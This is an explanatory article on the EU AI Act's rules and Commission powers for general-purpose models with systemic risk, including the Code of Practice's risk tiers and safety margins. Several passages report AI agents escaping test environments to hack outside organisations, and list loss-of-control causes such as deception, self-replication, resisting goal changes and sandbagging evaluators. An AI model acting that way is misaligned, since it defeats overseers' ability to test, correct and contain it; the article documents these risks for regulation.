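# The EU AI Office's powers to restrict or withdraw general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

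## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments adopted it in June 2024, and as a regulation it binds companies in every member state directly. Most of it covers products and services that contain AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V, a shorter part, covers the large models on which many of those products run, and its heaviest duties fall on the companies behind the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces Chapter V through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, test their models, request safeguards and impose fines. It can also request that a company restrict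 a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

The AI Act distinguishes between AI systems and AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot with its website and filters or a program that scores loan applications. A model is the trained network inside, and one model can be part of thousands of systems. The rules for systems depend on what people use the system for. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

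The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the Act's list of terms, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition covers both models that customers use over the internet and models they download, but excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, give large generative models as the typical example. They also treat having at least a billion parameters, the values set during training, as a sign of generality if the model was trained on a large amount of data.

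The Act's definition of systemic risk builds on two others. "Risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and the people they serve. The impact can come from the model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's questions and answers give two examples from the recitals: a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and an autonomous model that people can no longer properly control.

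Under this wording, the standard shifts as models improve, so a model that counts as most advanced this year may look ordinary in two years. A foreseeable harm is enough, so a risk can be called systemic before anyone is injured. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, however, and a harm that an older, weaker model could cause just as easily seems hard to include. Because the definition of risk includes probability, a company that understands a harm but cannot estimate its probability does not know the size of the risk. To classify models in practice, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, belongs in the systemic-risk class.

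A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, which can include offering it for free. Article 2 also covers providers in third countries if they place the model on the Union market, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A firm that builds someone else's model into its own product is a *downstream provider* and is responsible for the resulting system, while the model's maker is responsible for the model.

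The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, and Article 3 describes it as a function of the Commission. Every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, so a letter from the AI Office is legally a letter from the Commission.

### What every model provider must do

Article 53 sets the basic duties, which bind the maker of any general-purpose model, large or small. In the European Commission's *Article 53*, a text current to 27 July 2026, there are four of them:

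- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, ready for the AI Office on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

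Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities as necessary. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties towards authorities and downstream firms if they publish the model's weights (the parameters that training produced), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission explains in its questions and answers that others can more easily bypass or remove a model's safeguards once it has been published, so the provider may have to deal with the risks before release.

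### Four further duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties in addition to those in Article 53. The legal reference site activemind.legal reproduces the wording.

Providers must test the model with “standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art”, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A company might, for example, pay virologists to spend several weeks trying to get a new model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen and recording which approaches worked. According to Recital 114, providers should do this testing in particular before the model first goes on the market. Internal testers or independent outsiders can carry it out, “as appropriate”, so the Act does not require outside testing in every case.

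**Assess and mitigate systemic risks.** The duty covers “possible” systemic risks at Union level and their sources, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model. If the virologists succeed, the company has to work out how much the model would help a real attacker, find the source of the ability (perhaps a body of papers in the training data), and reduce the risk, for example by filtering requests or by removing the papers and retraining. Because the duty covers “possible” risks, a provider cannot postpone this work until it has proof that a danger is real. Recital 114 also describes the task as continuing throughout the model's life.

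Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An example would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) wiping a water utility's control software and doing lasting damage to the supply. The definition refers only to incidents involving AI *systems*, although the duty in Article 55 falls on providers of *models*. The link between the two is fairly easy to draw in the water utility's case, but it is less clear for an accident inside the developer's own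 laboratory, where there may be no product on the market.

Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The obvious threat is theft of the model's weights, which would let the thief run it on other machines without the company's filters and monitoring. To prevent this, a provider might limit the number of employees who can access the weights and log every attempt to copy them.

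Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much. It gives no figure for an acceptable chance of disaster, and terms such as “adequate” and “state of the art” leave much to judgement. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 fills some of the gap, mainly by having companies set their own criteria in advance. Until Europe has a harmonised technical standard for these duties, a provider that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Either way, the company does the first assessment and the regulator checks it.

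### Why the Commission, and not national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities to investigate AI systems on its territory, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A scientific panel of independent experts, a board and an advisory forum support both levels.

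The legislators' stated reason for supervising these models at Union level rather than nationally, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of centralised expertise and Union-wide synergies. In practice, a handful of companies make these models and offer the same one in every member state, often on the same day. Testing one takes scarce, expensive specialists, and twenty-seven national authorities testing it separately could reach different conclusions.

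Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over Chapter V and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office, according to the text in activemind.legal's *Article 88*. If the Commission does not act against a model provider, national authorities cannot step in under these rules. They can only ask the Commission to use its powers, where that is necessary and proportionate for their own work, and Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer. For example, if a French authority investigated a recruitment tool and traced the fault to the American model it was built on, the authority could deal with the tool itself but would have to ask the Commission to act on the model.

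The July 2026 amendments shifted slightly more enforcement from national authorities to the AI Office. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office has sole charge of AI systems made by the underlying model's developer or a company in the same corporate group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even where the model and system come from the same group. For the systems in its charge, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, the AI Office must answer within four months.

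A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model thus faces the same regulator under two sets of rules, one for models and one for systems. The amendments added the new inspection powers to the rules on systems and left the Commission's powers over models, in Articles 88 to 94, unchanged. The same regulation provides that the AI Office should have adequate resources for enforcement, but “without prejudice to the budgetary procedure”, so in practice the amount depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

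### The timetable

Providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, with transition rules for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained formal powers to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers began to apply |
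| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model providers began to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The last two rows often cause confusion. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which would otherwise have started in August 2026 and August 2027, and many people got the impression that the whole Act had been delayed. A guide for executives in the National Law Review lists this among the misconceptions its author hears most often from companies. The postponement did not change the duties of model providers or the Commission's powers over them. The legislators attributed it to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities,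 which had little bearing on models because their providers already had a Code of Practice to work from and the Commission as their supervisor.

### The powers in order of severity

Article 93 of the AI Act covers the European Commission's requests for safeguards, restriction, withdrawal and recall. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so those definitions apply to models by analogy. Withdrawal keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall goes further by retrieving or disabling products that users already have.

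Fines come last in the list below, but the Commission can impose one without taking the earlier steps first. Refusing an information request is punishable on its own, according to Stan's (2026) report for The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Losing the EU market could well cost a large company more than the maximum fine, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives from the consolidated text.

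1. **Information request (Article 91):** the Commission asks the provider for documents and other information about the model.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92):** the Commission tests the model, itself or through independent experts.
3. **Mitigation (Article 93):** the Commission requests safeguards after an evaluation has raised “serious and substantiated concern” of a systemic risk.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93):** the Commission requests that the provider limit the model's availability in the EU, take it off the market or call it back.
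5. **Fine (Article 101):** the provider pays up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

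## Which models and releases the powers reach

The Commission's strongest powers apply to a model only if it belongs to the systemic-risk class and its provider has placed it on the EU market. Companies can usually calculate whether a model is in the class. The market condition is harder to apply, especially to models that a company uses itself and never sells.

### How a model joins the systemic-risk class

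Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Benchmarks and other technical tests can establish high-impact capabilities, but most providers will first encounter the presumption that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

An engineer can estimate that figure before training starts. For a standard language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token, or short chunk of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20% over the threshold. With 100 billion parameters and the same text, the total would be 6 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply. Later work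 can still push the smaller model over the threshold, because the Act counts cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Another 5 × 10^24 operations of that kind would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

According to the trade news site PPC Land, none of the eight worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exceeds 3.8 billion parameters or 6.5 × 10^23 operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold.

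Article 52 gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the period starts when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", so the notice can be due before training ends. If the company in the example approves its 1.2 × 10^25 run on 1 March and expects to finish in July, the natural reading is that the notice is due by 15 March.

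A provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It must show, with substantiated arguments, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A plausible candidate is a model that came out far weaker than those already on sale because an expensive training run went wrong. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. The burden of proof is on the provider, so a company that does not know whether its model presents systemic risk cannot rebut the presumption.

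The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent experts. According to the WilmerHale article *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but must wait six months after the designation and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

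The Act addresses a common criticism of the threshold mainly through designation. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that training compute may soon become a poor proxy for risk as smaller specialised models improve and developers get better at distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model could acquire a dangerous skill with a small fraction of 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate such a model, and it can amend the threshold itself through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. But both depend on the Commission noticing the problem, whereas the presumption obliges the company to notify the Commission.

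### What places a model on the EU market

A provider can place a model on the market through channels such as software libraries, application programming interfaces (connections through which customers' programs send requests to a model), downloads and physical copies (Recital 97). An American company that sells a customer in Lisbon access to a model running on servers in Iowa has placed the model on the EU market.

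The July 2025 guidelines explain how the Commission reads this rule. They do not bind companies or courts, but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them. PPC Land reports that when a provider releases a product containing its own model, the duties for models and for systems both apply. A company that launches a chatbot built on its own model therefore also releases the model, even if it never offers the model separately.

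The guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers the provider's duties to apply from then on, through later development, release and use. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe therefore cannot wait until just before launch to assess the model's risks.

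Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, EUbusiness reports. The Commission will therefore find it hard to accuse a company of breaching Article 55 over such a model during the first year of its enforcement powers. The lifecycle approach could extend this grace period to newer versions. If a company trained a model in 2024, released it in early 2025 and brought out an improved version in 2026 without a new pre-training run, it could argue that the new version is still the old model. The Commission would have a good counterargument if the further training had added dangerous capabilities, since the transition was meant to give companies time to bring existing products into line.

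### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, that the AI Act may still cover such models. She begins with the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, a model for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. She also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. This work often happens entirely inside a company, so a law that applied only to released models would not cover it.

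The argument against coverage starts with the wording of Article 2. For AI systems, the article covers both placing on the market and "putting into service", which includes supply for the company's own use in the Union, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. On this reading, a company that gives a new model only to its own engineers has not placed the model on the market, because it has supplied it to no one else. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, and Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

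In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, Pistillo (2025) examines these objections and four possible routes to coverage. He responds to the argument from Article 2 by noting that engineers at a leading AI company usually use a model inside a system that gives it tools and permissions. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If in-house use counts as putting the system into service, the model is covered as well.

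The recital exempts a provider's own model used in purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Under the recital's next sentence, however, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". A systemic-risk model therefore cannot benefit from the exception, even if it only summarises staff meetings. A company could still argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a model is on the market. The research exclusion in Article 2(6) requires research to be the model's sole purpose, so it is hard to claim for a model that also writes code for the company's commercial chatbot.

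This route to coverage has two weak points. First, a company would argue that Recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" well beyond its definition in Article 3, and under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Second, a company's own use counts as putting into service only if it takes place in the Union, so a company whose staff use a model only in California has a much better defence than one that gives the same tool to its engineers in Dublin. Another part of Article 2 covers companies outside the EU when the output of their AI systems is used in the Union, but it does not refer to models.

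It therefore seems reasonable to argue that the powers cover a systemic-risk model that staff use in commercial work inside the EU, but doubtful that they cover a research model kept inside an American laboratory. The Hugging Face case is difficult because a research model of this kind may have caused harm in Europe.

### When a model causes harm during testing

On 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission had already sent both companies information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, quotes an unnamed Commission official who said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes its testing environment and affects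 the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that an agent that escaped during development had been put into service.

On the text alone, Scannell has the stronger argument. The official's test is whether a model affects the EU market, but the Act's test is whether someone has supplied the model on that market, and an escape is not a supply. The virus comparison is a good reason to want the law to apply, but it does not show that the law does apply. The final sentence of Article 2(8) helps the Commission a little because it removes testing "in real world conditions" from the exclusion. But the Act's rules on such testing assume a trial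 with an agreed plan and the informed consent of the people involved, which is very different from an accident.

The Commission has a stronger case when the company also sells models in the EU. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, so the Commission can ask how the company contained one of those models during training, and an escape at that stage is relevant evidence. The first information requests included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

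| Model that causes harm in a test | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market | The duties apply, including incident reporting and the assessment of risks from development |
| A model that the company later releases in the EU | The Commission can examine it after release and ask about the earlier escape; whether the Act applied at the time is in dispute |
| An unreleased systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use in commercial work | Coverage is arguable through Recital 97 |
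| An unreleased research model that runs only outside the EU | Probably outside the rules for models, though the Commission can still question the company about models it sells |

Even if the Commission won the argument over the last two cases, it would have nothing to withdraw from the market. It could ask for safeguards, but its main leverage would come from the company's other models. Either way, Article 2(8) requires companies to follow applicable EU law when they research and test, and a company whose agent breaks into someone else's servers may also face national computer crime laws.

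### Open weights, foreign providers and models withheld from Europe

A provider that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model for download places it on the market and does not qualify for the open-source exemptions. The provider remains responsible after release, although it no longer controls the copies and would find them hard to recall.

Responsibility can shift when another firm retrains the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if, roughly, the modification took more than a third of the compute used for the original. For a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 4 × 10^24, far more than most firms would use to adapt a downloaded model. A modification using much less compute could still remove the safeguards, and the firm responsible would not become a provider under this test. CERRE identifies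 a related gap in the Act, which barely addresses platforms that host large numbers of models, even though they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information.

The Act also binds providers outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and keep a copy for ten years after the release. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

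A provider can avoid the duties for a particular model by clearly keeping it out of the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer remains responsible when another firm builds its model into a product for the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. For example, if an American developer licenses its model to a software firm in Milan and the licence doesn't mention the EU, the developer has the duties of a model provider once the Italian firm launches its product. If the licence had ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the guidelines would treat the Italian firm as the model's provider, with duties it would probably struggle to meet.

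The threat to restrict a model in the EU puts little pressure on a company that is content to stay out of that market, since staying out already means giving up the revenue it would lose if the Commission had the model withdrawn. But most large developers sell several models and products in Europe, and if they withhold only the newest one, the Commission's powers still cover the others.

### Separate powers over the provider's own products

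Article 75, as amended in July 2026, also lets the AI Office enforce the rules for AI systems when the same company makes both the model and the system. The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a provider has broken those rules, and it can use its powers even before opening one. It can also recover the full cost of enforcement from a company that has broken the rules. Before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system in a member state, it must notify that country's authority.

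This route could avoid part of the dispute over in-house use, because the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the Union. If an AI company's Dublin office runs an agent that the company built on its own unreleased model, the agent can fall within Article 75 even if the model falls outside Chapter V. But the AI Office can enforce only the rules that apply to that system, and few apply to an ordinary in-house coding agent. The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the AI Office will mostly use these powers to enforce the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on certain manipulative systems, and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

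Article 75 also lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about a model. The authority can do this when it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get the information itself. The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant, and must do so within 30 days. In the recruitment tool example, the AI Office would have 30 days to respond to the French authority's request for information about the American model.

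## How the Code of Practice makes a company decide whether a model's risk is acceptable

Article 55 sets no limit on acceptable risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets the company decide what risk is acceptable but regulates how it decides. A company that signs the Code (a signatory) writes down its limits in advance, tests the model against them, decides whether to go ahead and gives the AI Office its reasons.

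The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide that chapter into ten commitments, most with several numbered measures. They wrote the chapter as independent experts, after consultations on the whole Code with more than 1,400 participants.

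### The framework

A company that signs the Code starts with a Safety and Security Framework, its own rulebook for systemic risk. In it, the company must describe and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For most risks these will be *risk tiers*, levels of danger it defines in advance, and it must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. If governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, it must explain how.

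The company must finish the framework, with all internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before release. The company in the earlier example had to give notice by 15 March of a training run due to end in July. If it gave notice on that day, it would need a finished framework by 12 April, about three months before training ended. It would therefore have to choose its limits before it could test the finished model against them.

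A signatory may change its risk limits at any time by updating its framework, as long as it records how and why and the framework remains at least state of the art. The AI Office gets the first version and every update, unredacted, within five business days of approval. The Code does not forbid a company from raising a limit the week before a launch, but the AI Office would be told of the change.

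Signatories must also review the framework at least once a year after release, checking whether it suits their models and whether they have followed it. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a near miss with a similar model.

### Identifying the risks

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. During training, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set, such as a certain amount of compute.

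Part of the identification is open-ended. The company lists possible risks in the areas named in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic. The Code's examples range from major accidents to threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

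- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** in the Code's words, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
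- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take important decisions.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, but because it is on this list, even a company whose leadership considers it far-fetched has to write scenarios for it, test for it and set risk tiers for it. The possible causes of loss of control in the Code include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. An AI company that uses its model to write the training code for the next one would have to consider that use when assessing this risk.

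### Analysing them

For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and continues to monitor the model after release.

The testing rules mainly guard against tests that make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities (elicitation) and match the skill of the attackers in the company's own scenarios. If a scenario involves a well-funded group that would retrain the model, typing questions into a chat window is not enough. Evaluators must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The company must give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with enough computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most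 risks.

Qualified evaluators from outside the company must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when a company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The company can then go ahead without an outside test, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk in question, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must either have been through the Code's whole process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In the second case, the company must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company can therefore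 skip the outside test of a new model by comparing it with an older one that never went through the process.

A company can estimate the risk without using a number. It can give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a pairing such as an unlikely event with a high impact. This is realistic, since nobody has good statistics on engineered pandemics or software that escapes human control. But two careful teams could disagree on whether the same results show a "moderate" or a "critical" risk, and the Code gives no way to settle the disagreement.

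### Setting the limits

Commitment 4, "systemic risk acceptance determination", covers this decision, and Measure 4.1 sets out the criteria. For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what the model can do, and it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If a new model has already reached the top tier, the company has to define a higher one.

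For risks outside the four specified ones, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it might judge a risk to fundamental rights by what complaints and audits reveal. It must use tiers for loss of control, which is one of the four, even if that risk is hard to measure.

The company must then explain how it will use its tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify why this *ensures* that the risk is acceptable. It must do the same for the overall risk. A model could stay below the limits for cyber-attacks and manipulation, yet the two abilities together could be useful enough to a criminal group to make the overall risk unacceptable.

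### The safety margin

When the company applies its criteria, it must leave a safety margin between its estimate of the risk and the limit it has set. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give the examples of a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users bypass or disable.

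In a hypothetical example, a company tests how well people without laboratory training can use its model to complete harmless tasks that require the same skills as growing a pathogen. It has decided that the model would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards if they completed 40% of the tasks. In the trial they complete 30%. However, with its last two models, the company later found better ways of prompting that raised the score by about 6 points. It also plans to add a web search tool after launch, which it expects to add another 5. The total is 41%, so the model needs further safeguards before release.

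| Step | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Trial result | 30% |
| Allowance for abilities the test missed | +6 points |
| Allowance for the planned search tool | +5 points |
| Result with safety margin | 41% |
| Company's limit | 40% |

The company might then add filters that block dangerous biology questions and argue that the risk with filters is acceptable. In that case, the margin would also have to allow for people getting past them, and the company would have to test the filters against determined attackers.

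The Code does not prescribe this method or a size for the margin. A rival with the same trial result could allow 2 points for missed abilities, leave the search tool for a later assessment and release the model. The AI Office could ask why the rival allowed only 2 points when its earlier tests had been off by more. The rival would find this hard to answer, because under the Code the margin should account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments, among other things.

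### Going ahead or stopping

Under Measure 4.2, the operative rule, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available or using it "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". A company must therefore find the risk acceptable before it goes ahead, but the Code does not say outright whether it breaks this rule by releasing a model while admitting that it cannot establish the risk.

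If the company finds the risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before it proceeds. As necessary, it holds the model back, restricts it through licence terms or limits on use, withdraws it or recalls it. It also adds safeguards and repeats the risk identification, analysis and decision. The Commission can request much the same steps under Article 93, but here the company takes them on its own judgement.

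Safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, starting with vetted customers. They must withstand deliberate attack. A separate security commitment requires the company to protect the model's weights against a defined set of attackers. The set must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also include insiders, which under the Code's glossary can be AI models.

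Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale. A signatory that found halfway through training that a model posed an unacceptable loss-of-control risk would have to stop and address the risk, even if it had no plans to sell the model. This goes further than the wording of the Act, which ties a provider's duties to placing a model on the market. But the European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones. A signatory that kept training such a model in an American laboratory would break its commitment, but it could argue that it had not broken the law.

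The Code requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, but does not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In an arrangement that the Code counts as sufficient, a committee of the board oversees risk management, while executives in charge of research or products own the risks. Another executive, who has no responsibility for the activities that create the risks, supports and monitors their work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that this work is adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies, puts Measure 4.2 and these rules on responsibility under one heading, decision making. They belong together because a company with strict limits can still release a dangerous model if the person who wants the launch also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

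### Uncertainty and the precautionary principle

The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through the safety margin. In Recital (g), signatories also recognise the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly where the available data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Under this principle, protective action need not wait for scientific certainty.

The recital states only one specific consequence of this. When they *identify* risks, signatories should extrapolate from how fast people are adopting models and how fast research is advancing. A company should keep a risk on its list if models look likely to be able to cause the harm in a year, even if today's models cannot. The recital does not require a company to hold a model back when the evidence is incomplete.

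A supervisor could still use it to argue for a wide safety margin. Another recital provides for interpreting all the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a margin that shrank as the evidence got worse would defeat that aim. The counterargument is that the drafters wrote an explicit rule about missing evidence elsewhere, for example for companies that find no outside evaluator, but not here. Even that rule only requires a company to take the extra uncertainty into account, and the company may still proceed.

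### The Model Report

A signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company in the example might write that its justification assumes that nobody outside the company has access to the version without filters. If someone then leaked that version, the company would have to update the report.

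Several other items show how far the company's evidence reaches:

- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and how the company obtained them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself;
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities brought out;
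- the limitations of each safeguard;
- available reports by outside evaluators or, if none took part, the reasons why.

The Code does not require a general statement of what the company does not know. An honest report would still include much of this information, because the company has to explain what it was unsure about to justify a safety margin.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately provides a shorter version with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the risk landscape. The Code does not require the company to wait or get approval before release, so the AI Office could first read reasoning it disagrees with when the model already has customers.

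The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risk has seriously weakened, for example after a serious incident or once the model gains new tools. If the cause is a change the company plans to release, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing it. Reports on the company's most capable models generally need updating every six months, unless the models' abilities and behaviour have stayed the same or a more capable model is due out in less than a month.

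The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken the safeguards if published.

### What signing means in law

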